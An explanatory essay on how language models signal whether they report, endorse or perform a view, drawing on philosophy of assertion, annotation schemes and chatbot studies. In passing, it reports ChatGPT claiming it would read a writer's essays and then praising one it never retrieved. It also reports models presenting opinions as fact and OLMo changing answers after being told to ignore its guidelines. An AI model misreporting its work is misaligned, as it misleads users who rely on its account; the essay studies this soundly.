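# How language models mark the difference between views they report and views they endorse

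## What is the difference between reporting a view and asserting it?

When people ask language models disputed questions, the answers mix several kinds of statements. Some report what other people think, some assert that something is true, and others argue a case because the user asked for one. The wording does not always make clear which is which, and a reader who confuses them will be wrong about who endorses the claim.

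Suppose a user asks whether their city should cap rents, and also asks for an opening line for a speech in favour of a cap. The invented answer below has a label after each sentence.

1. "Many economists say that rent caps shrink the supply of homes to let." (Reported)
2. "Caps are a blunt instrument." (Unmarked)
3. "Tenants' unions answer that caps 'keep neighbours together'." (Reported)
4. "I think your city should build more homes before it caps rents." (Endorsed)
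5. "Here is the opening line you asked for: Friends, nobody should lose a home to a spreadsheet." (Performed)

A reported view is a position that the speaker attributes to a person or group, called the holder, without vouching for it. The holder is the economists in sentence 1 and the unions in sentence 3. An endorsed view is a position that the speaker puts forward as its own view of what is true or right, as in sentence 4. A performed view is one that the model argues because the user requested it, as in sentence 5. An attribution cue is any feature of wording or layout that shows the reader who holds a view. Examples are "say", "I think", quotation marks, and the words "you asked for" in sentence 5, which show that the view is performed.

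Sentence 2 has no cue of its own to show whose view it is. It could be the model's verdict or a continuation of what the economists say, depending on how much of the text the phrase "many economists say" covers. The text a phrase like this covers is its attribution scope. An unmarked stance is an evaluative claim like Sentence 2, which doesn't make clear whose view it is.

### What a speaker takes on by asserting

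The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. Philosophers have found it hard to say what that act consists in. A familiar answer, that the speaker presents a proposition as true, does not distinguish asserting from guessing, because someone who guesses also presents a proposition as true in some sense.

Some accounts add that speakers take responsibility for what they assert. C. S. Peirce held that a person who asserts something becomes liable to social or moral penalties if it proves false, unless there is a sufficient excuse. William Alston likewise held that the speaker knowingly opens herself to blame. For Robert Brandom, the speaker must defend her claim against legitimate challenges, and the hearer gains the right to claim whatever follows from it. In John MacFarlane's version, the speaker can leave the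 defence to someone whose testimony she relied on. Otherwise she must defend the claim or withdraw it.

To assert something is to put it forward as true and take responsibility for it. This is a working definition. Some philosophers instead treat assertion as the expression of a belief, and others define it by the rule that one may assert only what one knows. Responsibility accounts are more practical for texts whose author's mind is hard to inspect, because they do not depend on what the author believes. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a teacher named Stella firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution, and she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. On a responsibility account, this is an ordinary assertion even though Stella does not believe it. She is responsible for giving her pupils reasons for the claim,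 and she can do so by citing the evidence.

A reader can ask whether a language model words a claim the way a speaker with this kind of responsibility would, without settling the separate dispute over whether a model can bear that responsibility at all.

### What a report leaves open

The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that a sentence can contain a claim its speaker does not make. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone says that if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street. The speaker asserts the whole conditional, but not that it is raining. The clause after "say" works similarly. Someone who utters sentence 1 asserts something about economists but has not yet asserted anything about rents.

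Researchers who build programs to extract claims from text use the same distinction. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) works through a sentence in which a company, Trurit Inc., says something about a "phasing". The writer vouches that the company said it, but the phasing itself is labeled true from the company's perspective and unknown from the writer's. FactBank, a collection of texts labeled for how factual each event is, follows the same principle. *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) explains that "Peter affirmed P" presents P as certain for Peter and does not commit the writer either way.

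A speaker who reports a view can deny it in the same sentence, but a speaker who asserts it can't do so without contradicting herself. "Many economists say that rent caps shrink supply, and they are wrong" is consistent, while "Rent caps shrink supply, and they do not" is contradictory. The speaker also has to defend different things in each case. If she only reports the view, she should be able to say which economists hold it, but she doesn't have to show that rent caps shrink supply, because she never claimed that they do.

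That reply is not always available. Some verbs commit the speaker along with the holder. *Author Commitment and Social Power* (2018), which labels beliefs in written messages, counts "Sara knows John will submit the report on-time" as the writer's own commitment, because of "knows". Context matters too. If a user asks "Do rent caps shrink supply?" and the model answers only "Most economists say they do", many readers will take that as a yes. Philosophers disagree about whether a claim conveyed this indirectly is asserted or only implied. Readers also consider how reliable they think the holder is. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) describes a case in which annotators took an event as fact although the sentence only reported someone's account of it, and it lists the speaker's authority among the influences on such judgements. So a report may settle a claim in the reader's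 mind even though the speaker has not explicitly committed to it.

A speaker can also report a view and endorse it at the same time. Someone who says "As economists have shown, rent caps shrink supply" attributes the claim to economists and also vouches for it. *Attribute*, a guide for people who annotate such wording by hand, therefore has two labels. The first is for a writer who passes on an idea while having essentially no stake in it. The second, "endorse", is for a writer who accepts the idea as valid and reliable.

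### Quotation and performance

Quotation marks concern words as well as views. Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. In "Jim went to Paris", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), the speaker uses the name to talk about a man. In "'Jim' has three letters", the speaker mentions the name to talk about the word itself. The contrast is easy to grasp intuitively, but philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition.

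Reports of speech can be direct, indirect or mixed. In direct quotation, the speaker reproduces the holder's words. In indirect quotation, she gives their content in her own words ("Quine said that quotation has a certain anomalous feature"). Sentence 3 of the invented answer is mixed, because the model both mentions the unions' phrase "keep neighbours together" and uses it to convey what the unions claim. The quotation marks show that the phrase is the unions'. As in an indirect report, the model may or may not agree with it.

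Performed speech lacks the speaker's commitment for another reason. An actor who says on stage that he is in the biology department does not invite the audience to believe that he himself thinks so. Declarative sentences can also fail to be assertions in everyday settings. In *Straight talk*, Eriksson (2009) mentions a person who says "It is raining" merely to test his voice. Such a speaker does not owe anyone reasons for thinking that it is raining.

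Such speech is not insincere. Eriksson describes, and then questions, the orthodox view that a speech act is sincere if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses. His example of insincerity is a witness who knows that Jane stole a car and asserts that John did. The witness takes on responsibility for a claim he disbelieves, so the hearer has a grievance when the truth comes out. The actor and the writer of a debate speech take on no such responsibility, as long as the audience knows that they are not speaking for themselves. Without the words "you asked for" in sentence 5, the audience might not know this.

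The sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker into three roles, which Gill (2023) sets out in *Footing*. The animator voices the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the one whose beliefs or sentiments they express. In ordinary talk one person usually fills all three roles, but different people can fill them. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, give the example of a head of state's press secretary, who voices words that a speechwriter may have written. The head of state is the principal, whom they define as the party socially responsible for what the secretary says. A model that writes a campaign speech on request resembles the speechwriter, because it chooses the words without being the principal. In sentence 4, however, the wording presents the model as all three.

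### Confidence and citation

Weakening a claim is different from attributing it to someone else, though readers can easily confuse the two. "Rent caps probably shrink supply" is a weaker claim than "Rent caps shrink supply", but it is still the speaker's claim, and the speaker still needs some grounds for "probably". *Author Commitment and Social Power* uses one label for writers who present something as possible without strongly believing it and another for writers who attribute the belief to another person or group. The strength of a belief and the speaker's commitment to it can also vary independently. "The unions are certain that caps work" reports a strong belief without committing the speaker to any view about caps, while "I suspect that caps work" commits the speaker weakly.

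Much research on language models concerns only confidence. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared how assertively a model explained its judgments of whether political statements were true with an estimate of its internal certainty. The two were only weakly related for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote over-assertive explanations when its internal certainty was low. Correcting this defect would not tell readers whose view a claim is. If a model changed "shrink" to "probably shrink", readers still wouldn't know that the claim came from economists.

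Citation is harder to distinguish from reporting a view, partly because "attribution" can refer to both. In research on AI systems, the word commonly refers to whether the evidence an answer cites supports each of its claims, as in *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of an answer that calls the emperor penguin the tallest penguin in the world and cites a document. The citation supports a claim that the answer itself makes. But in "Ruiz argues that caps fail", with a footnote to an (invented) article by Ruiz, the footnote shows where Ruiz argued this, and the writer may think Ruiz is wrong.

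A standard test for citations does not distinguish reporting a view from asserting it. Under the definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), a statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary hearer would agree that it holds "according to" the source. If a model reads Ruiz's article and writes "Caps fail" with a footnote to it, the sentence passes because caps do fail according to Ruiz. But the model has asserted Ruiz's opinion as fact. An answer can therefore cite every sentence correctly and still misinform the reader about who believes what.

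### How the marking goes wrong

The "Caps fail" sentence is an example of attribution loss, the error of restating someone's view as fact without saying whose view it is. Misattribution names the wrong person or source as holding the view. In disguised endorsement, the speaker presents their own view as what "experts" or "many people" think. Unmarked stance, as in sentence 2, leaves the reader to guess what the speaker thinks. The examples in the table are also invented.

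| Error | Who in fact holds the view | Sentence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution loss | Many economists say that caps shrink supply | "Caps shrink supply." |
| Misattribution | Tenants' unions say that caps keep neighbours together | "Landlords say that caps keep neighbours together." |
| Disguised endorsement | The model itself favours building first | "Many experts think cities should build first." |
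| Unmarked stance | The reader cannot tell | "Caps are a blunt instrument." |

Language models do lose attribution in practice. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about the legal fight over TikTok, supplying up to 300 documents, and checked the answers sentence by sentence. One answer presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Others hedged with "is seen as" without specifying by whom. The study shows that the error occurs in tools people use, but with 40 answers on a single topic and one annotator, it gives little evidence of how often. People hedged this way before language models did. *Attribute* has a category for hearsay such as "It is said that he lied about his age", where the writer indicates that there is a source but doesn't identify it.

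Disguised endorsement is harder to catch because the sentence may be true. Many experts may in fact think that cities should build first, but the speaker is wrong to use them to hide that the view is also his own. People do something similar out of tact. Gill discusses a patient who wanted to raise with her doctor the possibility that a blood transfusion had given her AIDS. She presented the worry as her children's and smiled at it, which let her bring it up without claiming the fear as her own. Her doctor could at least watch her face and ask about it, while someone reading "many experts think" has only the phrase to judge by.

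Readers assume that unmarked statements are the author's and that attribution to others will be signalled, according to a passage in UEFAP's *Reading Skills for Academic Study*. The linguist John Sinclair called the unmarked parts of a text "averral". By this rule, "Caps are a blunt instrument" is the model's own assertion, but the sentence directly follows a report of what economists say, so a reader could reasonably attribute it to them. Adding "I think" would make clear that the view is the model's, but it would not show that the model would give the same verdict tomorrow or to another user. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) observes, of a score that counts such phrases, that inserting "I think" takes no effort.

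A person who relies on the answer needs these distinctions to know what to check. If the sentence reports a view, they can check whether the holder said it and whether the holder is worth listening to. Hagar and colleagues point out that when the attribution disappears, journalists can no longer judge whether the speaker is trustworthy. If the sentence is the model's own claim, the reader can ask for the model's reasons. A city councillor who reads "Caps shrink supply" and repeats it in a debate has no source to give anyone who doubts it. If the answer had kept the words "many economists say", the councillor could have asked which economists.

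## Can a language model assert anything in its own voice?

The sentence "I think your city should build more homes before it caps rents" presents the model as a speaker with a view. Philosophers disagree about whether any such speaker exists. Some hold that a model cannot assert anything, because it has no beliefs or nothing to lose by being wrong. Others hold that its output is close enough to assertion, that the speaker is a character the model plays, or that the real speaker is the company behind it.

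Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which the philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller compare an employee's announcement over an airport loudspeaker with the same words coming from a computer. If the employee makes an assertion, they ask, why doesn't the computer? If the announcement is that a flight now leaves from gate 12, for example, passengers can use it to find their plane whether it comes from the employee or the computer.

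### The case against

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. If models have no beliefs and make no decisions, they can't assert. This objection does not require speakers to believe everything they assert. The teacher Stella does not believe what she tells her pupils about evolution, but she is capable of believing it, and she chooses to say it. (The same tie between asserting and believing makes "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sound absurd, a puzzle called Moore's paradox that *Assertion and Belief* (2026) takes up for language models.)

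In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) illustrate the need for intention with ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The sentence is true, but the ants have not told anyone anything. Paul Grice's account requires more. The speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to have that recognition as part of their reason for believing.

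In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) rely on accountability instead. They require an asserter's outputs to have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be accurate. A model trained only to predict text fails this requirement because its outputs are only supposed to be likely, though further training for correctness may change that. They also require that others can sanction the asserter. On Williams and Bayne's account of this idea, hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can track how often a chatbot is right, and human ratings shape its behaviour in training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot, which would probably require it to be conscious or care about something.

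Their example is a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its own record, yet it does not seem to assert the temperature. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks more than interests. It cannot defend or explain a reading, or switch from stating things to quoting or pretending. If it had those abilities, they argue, it would be less obvious that it asserts nothing. So the example does not show that assertion requires having something to lose.

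Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, deny that the outputs mean anything. If they were right, a model's "economists say" would not attribute a view to economists. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, answer that a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without the system meaning anything by it. They discuss a writer, Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT how it would know which of her essays were strongest. It said it would read them, then praised an essay it had not retrieved. Calling that answer false presupposes that the words had their normal meaning. On this view, readers can interpret attribution cues in a model's answer even if nobody asserts anything by them.

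### Something close to assertion

Freiman and Miller call a machine's output quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to seem like testimony to the user and if it conforms to a norm like the one that governs testimony. The computer's gate announcement qualifies. Almotahari explains the idea behind this view before rejecting it. The idea is that perhaps a hearer gains knowledge whenever some information inside the speaker reliably causes the sentence, whether or not that information counts as a belief.

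Almotahari replies that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker takes the hearer's goal into account and acts accordingly, an attitude he calls discursive respect. We owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. He argues that we owe language models no such respect, so they do not have it for us, and without it they cannot assert. The argument depends heavily on the premise that we owe models no such respect, which people who take the moral status of AI systems seriously will dispute. It also depends on his choice to reserve "assertion" for a particular way of transmitting knowledge, which he acknowledges is partly a choice about terminology.

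In the loudspeaker case, the employee may be reading out a message from the airline, in which case she voices the words but is not their principal. Passengers would still learn the gate from her, so learning it from a computer does not show that the computer speaks on its own account. Passengers can also check the gate, and over time they can learn that the announcements are reliable. Nobody has a comparable record for an opinion such as "your city should build more homes before it caps rents". Quasi-testimony therefore better explains how a model can inform people than how it could endorse a contested opinion.

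Williams and Bayne defend a graded view of assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing something like asserting, though she still only partly understands words and other minds. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do it too. Chatbots defend and explain claims, and often withdraw them when shown to be wrong. They also switch between modes, such as answering factual questions and telling stories. We fault a model for a false answer to a factual question but not for a false sentence in a story, which suggests that only the answer presents something as fact. Even harsh critics rely on this contrast. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and objects that the model has asserted this without justification.

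Williams and Bayne also cite evidence that models have states resembling beliefs. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found patterns of internal activity in two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. The models therefore have internal states that vary with truth and affect what they write, which is part of what a belief does. Whether that is enough to count as a belief depends on how strictly one defines belief.

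### The model as a character

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's output is "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful", and that users treat it as the speech of a made-up person. He starts from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries at a character's death.

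Make-believe can convey facts, as when someone explains where the town of Crotone is by saying that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, add that users need not be aware of pretending, just as people find stars by Orion's belt without thinking about a hunter. But they think apologies are different, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry tells the user only about the fictional chatbot. A chatbot's statement "I think your city should build more homes first" seems to fall between these cases. The user can weigh the advice, which concerns the real city, but "I think" concerns only the adviser, and if the adviser is fictional, nobody holds the view.

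Mallory attributes the difference between a pocket calculator and a chatbot to how convincing the fiction is. Williams and Bayne object that modern chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as in appearance.

Shanahan and colleagues (2023) treat a chatbot's behaviour as role play and avoid crediting the system with human mental states, according to the summary in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). On this account, the helpful assistant is also a role, which seems to make every view the model endorses a performed one. The roles still differ in whether the user requested them, since a user who asks for a campaign speech has not also asked for the assistant role.

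Researchers have tested whether a model playing a character also has views of its own. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama and Qwen models play historical figures such as Darwin. They then attributed to the model a claim the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A Llama model trained on 300 in-character answers defended these outdated beliefs only 14% of the time, but defended beliefs of the period that are still accepted 65% of the time. It often backed down while staying in character. Measurements of its internal activity were consistent with this, as the training barely moved the false claims towards what the model otherwise represented as true.

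The researchers also used a deeper method that trains a character's worldview into the model, and Llama then defended the character's outdated beliefs 62% of the time. This weakens the comparison to an actor with views of its own. The default assistant is also a product of training, so a model might stand by the assistant's views because training made them part of the character.

Other experiments find traces of the model in the roles it plays. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared what characters did at 3,846 decision points in stories with what the same model did without the character description. In about three-quarters of the choices, the character would have accepted the model's default. In the rest, the model held back where the character would have pressed on. The "I" can also change when researchers alter the model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026),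 Google's Gemma 2, playing a judge, introduced itself as an AI called Judge LawBot. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant persona, it called itself "Judgement" and claimed to come from a "Legal Forge".

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the possibility that characters really have beliefs. They reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls a lasting conversational partner an illusion, partly because data centres in different places may process successive replies. Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation itself, where user and model each try to predict the other. They argue that if we need to credit the character with beliefs to predict the exchange well, it is plausible that the character has them. This step assumes, without argument, that usefulness for prediction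 is enough for having beliefs. If each conversation produces its own character, two users could also meet characters with opposite views on rent caps, and neither view would belong to the model as a whole.

### The company as speaker

An older proposal treats people or organisations as the real speakers. In an example from Philip Nickel that Williams and Bayne discuss, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department endorses in advance.

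The loudspeaker fits this account well, because the airport decided what to announce and a passenger who goes to the wrong gate can complain to the airport. It is harder to find a principal for a chatbot's advice on rents, since no one at the company chose that sentence, and perhaps no one even considered the question. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem. A stand-in that reads a script is only a conduit, which does not describe a chatbot that composes its own answers well. If the stand-in instead has the freedom of a spokesperson, it makes assertions about what its principal believes, so we must still ask whether a model can assert anything.

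Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also rejects the proposal and says responsibility for the speech seems to belong to the chatbot. He concludes that either chatbots do not speak at all or we must broaden our notion of responsibility. In any case, a company can be liable for an answer without being its speaker, just as a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty thermometer without having asserted the temperature.

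### Where the first person comes from

If models speak for themselves, one might look for evidence in what they write about themselves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements through the training of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published intermediate versions. She also counted phrases in four collections of text. Two of these, the Pile and Dolma, are huge general collections of the kind used in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The other two, which are much smaller, contain example dialogues for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to answer as an assistant, and pairs of better and worse answers for preference training. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

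| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0.00 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Šekrst expected OLMo to pick up the assistant's stock denials in pretraining, because Dolma already contains chatbot transcripts, but it had not done so even after four trillion tokens. At that stage, 74% of its first-person statements as an AI came when prompts asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens then made such statements part of its normal answers.

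She also measured the log probability the models assigned to ten statements about their own mental states, such as "I feel anxious today", and to matched statements about others, such as "You feel anxious today". At the end of OLMo's pretraining, the average was 0.15 higher for the statements about self. It was 0.36 lower after supervised fine-tuning, 0.21 lower after preference training, and 0.22 lower in the released model.

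First-person phrases are less dominant in the example dialogues than in Dolma, which could explain this reversal more simply than the model learning that it has no feelings. But this explanation predicts that the changes in the text and in the model would go together, and they did not in the seven cases Šekrst could compare. She first took the reversal as evidence against a self-model, but in the end drew no conclusion from it.

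The released OLMo model's answers about itself also varied with the wording of the question. Asked whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 responses. When asked for one word and no hedging, it answered no in 15 and yes in 9. When told to ignore its guidelines, it answered yes in 19. Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence about a model's inner states only if it stays the same under such rewording. If the model was deliberately trained to use that phrasing, the report must also depend on an internal state that researchers can identify separately and alter.

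The counts are a reason not to take "I don't have personal opinions" as evidence that a model has none, or "I think" as evidence that it has one. But these models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, and a learned phrase can still be true, since people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. The claim that rent caps shrink supply is different because it is about housing, not the model, and a reader can check it against evidence.

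### A working definition of endorsement

A reader doesn't need to settle whether a language model can assert anything in its own voice to know whether it is merely reporting a view. As a working definition, a model endorses a claim when it states the claim without attributing it to anyone else and gives the same answer when asked about it directly and in varied wording. A claim introduced with "I think" counts as unattributed because the phrase names no one else who holds the view.

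Suppose the model has written that the city should build before it caps rents. A user could ask whether the model itself recommends this, or say that a friend wants the cap first and ask whether the friend is right. If the model keeps to its advice, it endorses that advice. If it changes its answer to suit the user, it did not endorse the claim, even though it worded the original sentence as an endorsement. The line from the campaign speech is not an endorsement if the model drops it once the user asks for the model's own view. OLMo's denial of consciousness is not an endorsement either, because requesting a one-word answer changed many of the replies.

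A speaker who stands by a claim should still withdraw it when given good reasons, and a single retraction does not settle whether the speaker endorsed it. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the role-playing Llama model failed to defend about a third of the true statements. Endorsement in this sense comes in degrees, and measuring it requires testing repeatedly whether the model stands by a claim when the phrasing changes.

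Butlin and Viebahn could object that a model that repeats its advice under every wording has not taken responsibility for it, because the model has nothing to lose if the advice is bad. Meeting the definition does not imply that the model has taken responsibility, and a reader should not treat a stable answer as a promise.

Defenders of quasi-testimony could find the definition too strict, because the gate announcement informs passengers even though the loudspeaker can't answer questions. People who look for belief-like states could find it too lax, because a model can defend a claim that it does not represent as true. After the deeper character training, Llama defended most of its character's outdated beliefs, but the internal measure for those beliefs rose by only about 0.12 on a scale where the model's typical false statement scores 0 and its typical true statement scores 1.

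On the role-play account, the definition doesn't specify who endorses the claim. A chatbot thoroughly trained to play Darwin could pass the test for endorsing the existence of the aether. Testing a chatbot in its ordinary assistant role, without asking it to play another character, at least establishes which character the user is dealing with, though Mallory would still call the endorsement fictional.

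Those who treat the company as the speaker could object that the definition relies on the wrong evidence. A model may answer steadily only because the developer trained in a policy, and its answer may express the company's official position even if it changes with the wording of the question. A shop's chatbot might give different answers about the refund policy when a customer rephrases the question, but the shop still has a policy, and the customer can ask the shop what it is.

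## Which cues in a text show whose view it is?

English writers show who holds a view mostly through first-person phrases, "according to", reporting verbs, quotation marks and adverbs such as "rightly". Headings, lists and links can also show it. Most of these cues have a second use, such as expressing doubt or adding authority, and few of them show where a reported view ends.

### First-person phrases and "according to"

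"I think" marks a view as the speaker's own, but it can also express doubt. If a user asks for the model's opinion of rent caps, "I think they fail" shows that the verdict is the model's. But "I think it did", in answer to whether the city capped rents last year, mainly indicates that the model may be wrong.

Some phrases with "I" introduce other people's views. Simons's *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition* (2007) discusses the sentence "I hear that Mary won the prize", in which the speaker passes on hearsay. A reader could also take a chatbot's "I understand that caps shrink supply" as a report of what others say.

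"To me" limits a claim to the speaker's own experience. In an example from Beltrama's *Subjective assertions are Weak*, Sue says that a cake "tastes good to me", and Sam can't sensibly answer "No, it doesn't!" Without "to me", Sam can object, but an evaluation still carries less force than a factual claim. Beltrama showed 54 people dialogues in which Greg says "The movie was awesome" or "The movie was set in 1995" and Mary listens in silence. They rated from 1 to 7 whether the claim was now part of the pair's mutual knowledge. The ratings were about 4.6 for factual claims, 3.8 for evaluations and 2.1 when Greg had only asked a question. Listeners probably treat an unmarked stance such as "Caps are a blunt instrument" in a similar way, as a claim that isn't settled until someone agrees.

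"According to" tells readers who holds a view, but often not how much of the sentence that view covers. In "According to the unions, caps help tenants, and the city should adopt one", either the unions or the writer could be recommending a cap. The phrase can also add authority or doubt, depending on the source. Most readers would trust a count of home sales "according to the land registry", but fewer would believe that a flat is spacious "according to the landlord".

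### Reporting verbs

Changing only the verb changes what the writer is committed to:

1. "The mayor says that caps shrink supply."
2. "The mayor claims that caps shrink supply."
3. "The mayor shows that caps shrink supply."
4. "The mayor admits that caps shrink supply."

One test is to add "but they don't" to each sentence. The writer can add this to the first two sentences without contradiction. It is unsurprising after "claims", because writers often choose that verb when they have doubts. After "shows" it is a contradiction, because nobody can show something false. "Admits" normally presents the claim as true and unwelcome to the mayor, but a writer could cancel that impression by explaining that the mayor gave in to pressure and admitted something untrue.

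Another test is to negate the verb. "The mayor won't admit that caps shrink supply" still suggests that they do, but "The mayor hasn't shown that caps shrink supply" and "The mayor didn't say that caps shrink supply" leave open whether they do. Ohio State University's *Evaluating state-of-the-art models of speaker commitment* gives a similar pair of examples. A speaker who says "John did not discover that Bill lied" is committed to the claim that Bill lied, but one who says "John didn't say that Bill lied" is not.

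Linguists call verbs like "discover" and "know" factive because speakers normally take the clause after them for granted. In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser ran six experiments on 20 verbs and phrases and found little support for a sharp line between factive and non-factive ones. For instance, people write sentences like "Doctors falsely informed my parents that I was dying," although some linguists had thought that "inform" guarantees the truth of what follows. *Experimental paradigms* sorts the same 20 items by their traditional classes and puts "admit", "acknowledge" and "prove" in a middle group called optionally factive. A writer who uses one of these verbs may endorse a claim without meaning to.

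### When a report answers the question

"Say" is a neutral verb by both tests, but a speaker can still use it to assert the view being reported. Simons explains this by an utterance's main point, roughly the proposition that makes it relevant to the conversation. "Experts say that caps shrink supply" is a statement about the experts if someone has asked what they told a committee. If the question was whether caps shrink supply, the main point is that they do, and "experts say" gives the evidence.

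On this account, the sentence has the same meaning both times, and the hearer infers the rest. Suppose someone asks "Who was Louise with last night?" and the speaker replies "Henry believes that Louise was with Bill last night." Henry's belief doesn't itself answer the question, so the hearer, assuming the speaker is trying to help, concludes that she is offering what Henry believes as the answer. The hearer may also conclude that she lacks the evidence to say it outright.

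Simons denies that the speaker strictly asserts this answer. If the reply to another question is "Henry thinks that she's left town", someone can object "But she hasn't" or "No he doesn't". For Simons, "No he doesn't" denies what the speaker said, while "But she hasn't" only rejects it as an answer. So the speaker can offer "she's left town" as an answer while taking full responsibility only for the claim that Henry thinks so.

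Simons (2019) later tested how people interpret such replies. In one dialogue, someone asks whether Lili is coming to the movie, a second person answers "Jeff said she's not coming out tonight", and Cate says "That's too bad." Participants wrote down what Cate thought was too bad. In four of the five dialogues, 16 to 20 of the 20 participants named the reported claim. In those same four dialogues, only 1 to 9 named the claim when the second speaker merely implied it, as with "She's working". Simons concluded that the clause after "said" contributes to the conversation in its own right.

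The fifth dialogue had the opposite result. The reply, about a book, was "Fran thought it was really boring", and 14 participants took Cate to be responding to the fact that Fran held that opinion. Perhaps readers attribute evaluations to the people who hold them more readily than they do facts, but one dialogue can't separate that from the effect of the word "thought".

In a second experiment, the questions were about the person who had spoken, so the report itself answered them. Participants still nearly always connected Cate's response to the reported claim when the verb was "said". With "going around saying", only 10 of 26 did, and some wrote that the man was gossiping or spreading a rumour.

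These studies were small and used invented dialogues, and responding to a claim is different from thinking the speaker vouches for it. Simons imagines someone who is asked whether Donald Trump is guilty of collusion and replies, "Well, Giuliani says he's completely innocent." The reply puts Trump's innocence up for discussion, but Rudy Giuliani was Trump's lawyer, so the hearer should infer that the speaker is not committed to the claim.

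A writer can give the claim more prominence by moving the reporting phrase to the middle or end of the sentence, as in "Caps shrink supply, economists say." In *Parenthetically-embedded questions*, Roberts treats "The world, she said, is coming to an end" as true in the same circumstances as "She said that the world is coming to an end." But the linguist Joan Hooper, quoted in Koev's *Parentheticality, assertion strength, and discourse*, held that putting the claim first makes it the main assertion.

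In arguments, people often report a view to support their own. Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, give the example of a speaker who wants everyone to be vegan and adds, "Environmental scientists proved that vegan diets reduce meat production by 73%." They treat the figure as the speaker's main contribution and the scientists as support for it. They say reported speech usually works this way in argument, although they did not measure how often. People also report views to attack them, sometimes after distorting them.

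The study measured how well programs find reported claims in 242 examples from the 2016 US presidential debates and Reddit discussions of them. An older program, trained on news articles, failed to detect the reporting verb or other cue word in 168 of the examples. The cues that work in newspapers are evidently a poor guide to how people report each other's claims in debate.

### How annotators record commitment

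FactBank is a collection of news texts labeled for factuality. Its annotators judge whether each event happened according to the writer, and separately according to anyone whose view the writer reports. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) gives them labels for whether a source presents the event as certain, probable or possible, and as having happened or not. Another label is for a source who doesn't know or doesn't commit.

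Reports can also contain other reports. In "Intel said that last week a customer discovered two flaws", the word "discovered" would normally commit the writer to the flaws being real. Because it comes after "Intel said", a writer who is asked about the flaws can still answer, "I don't know, this is what Intel says."

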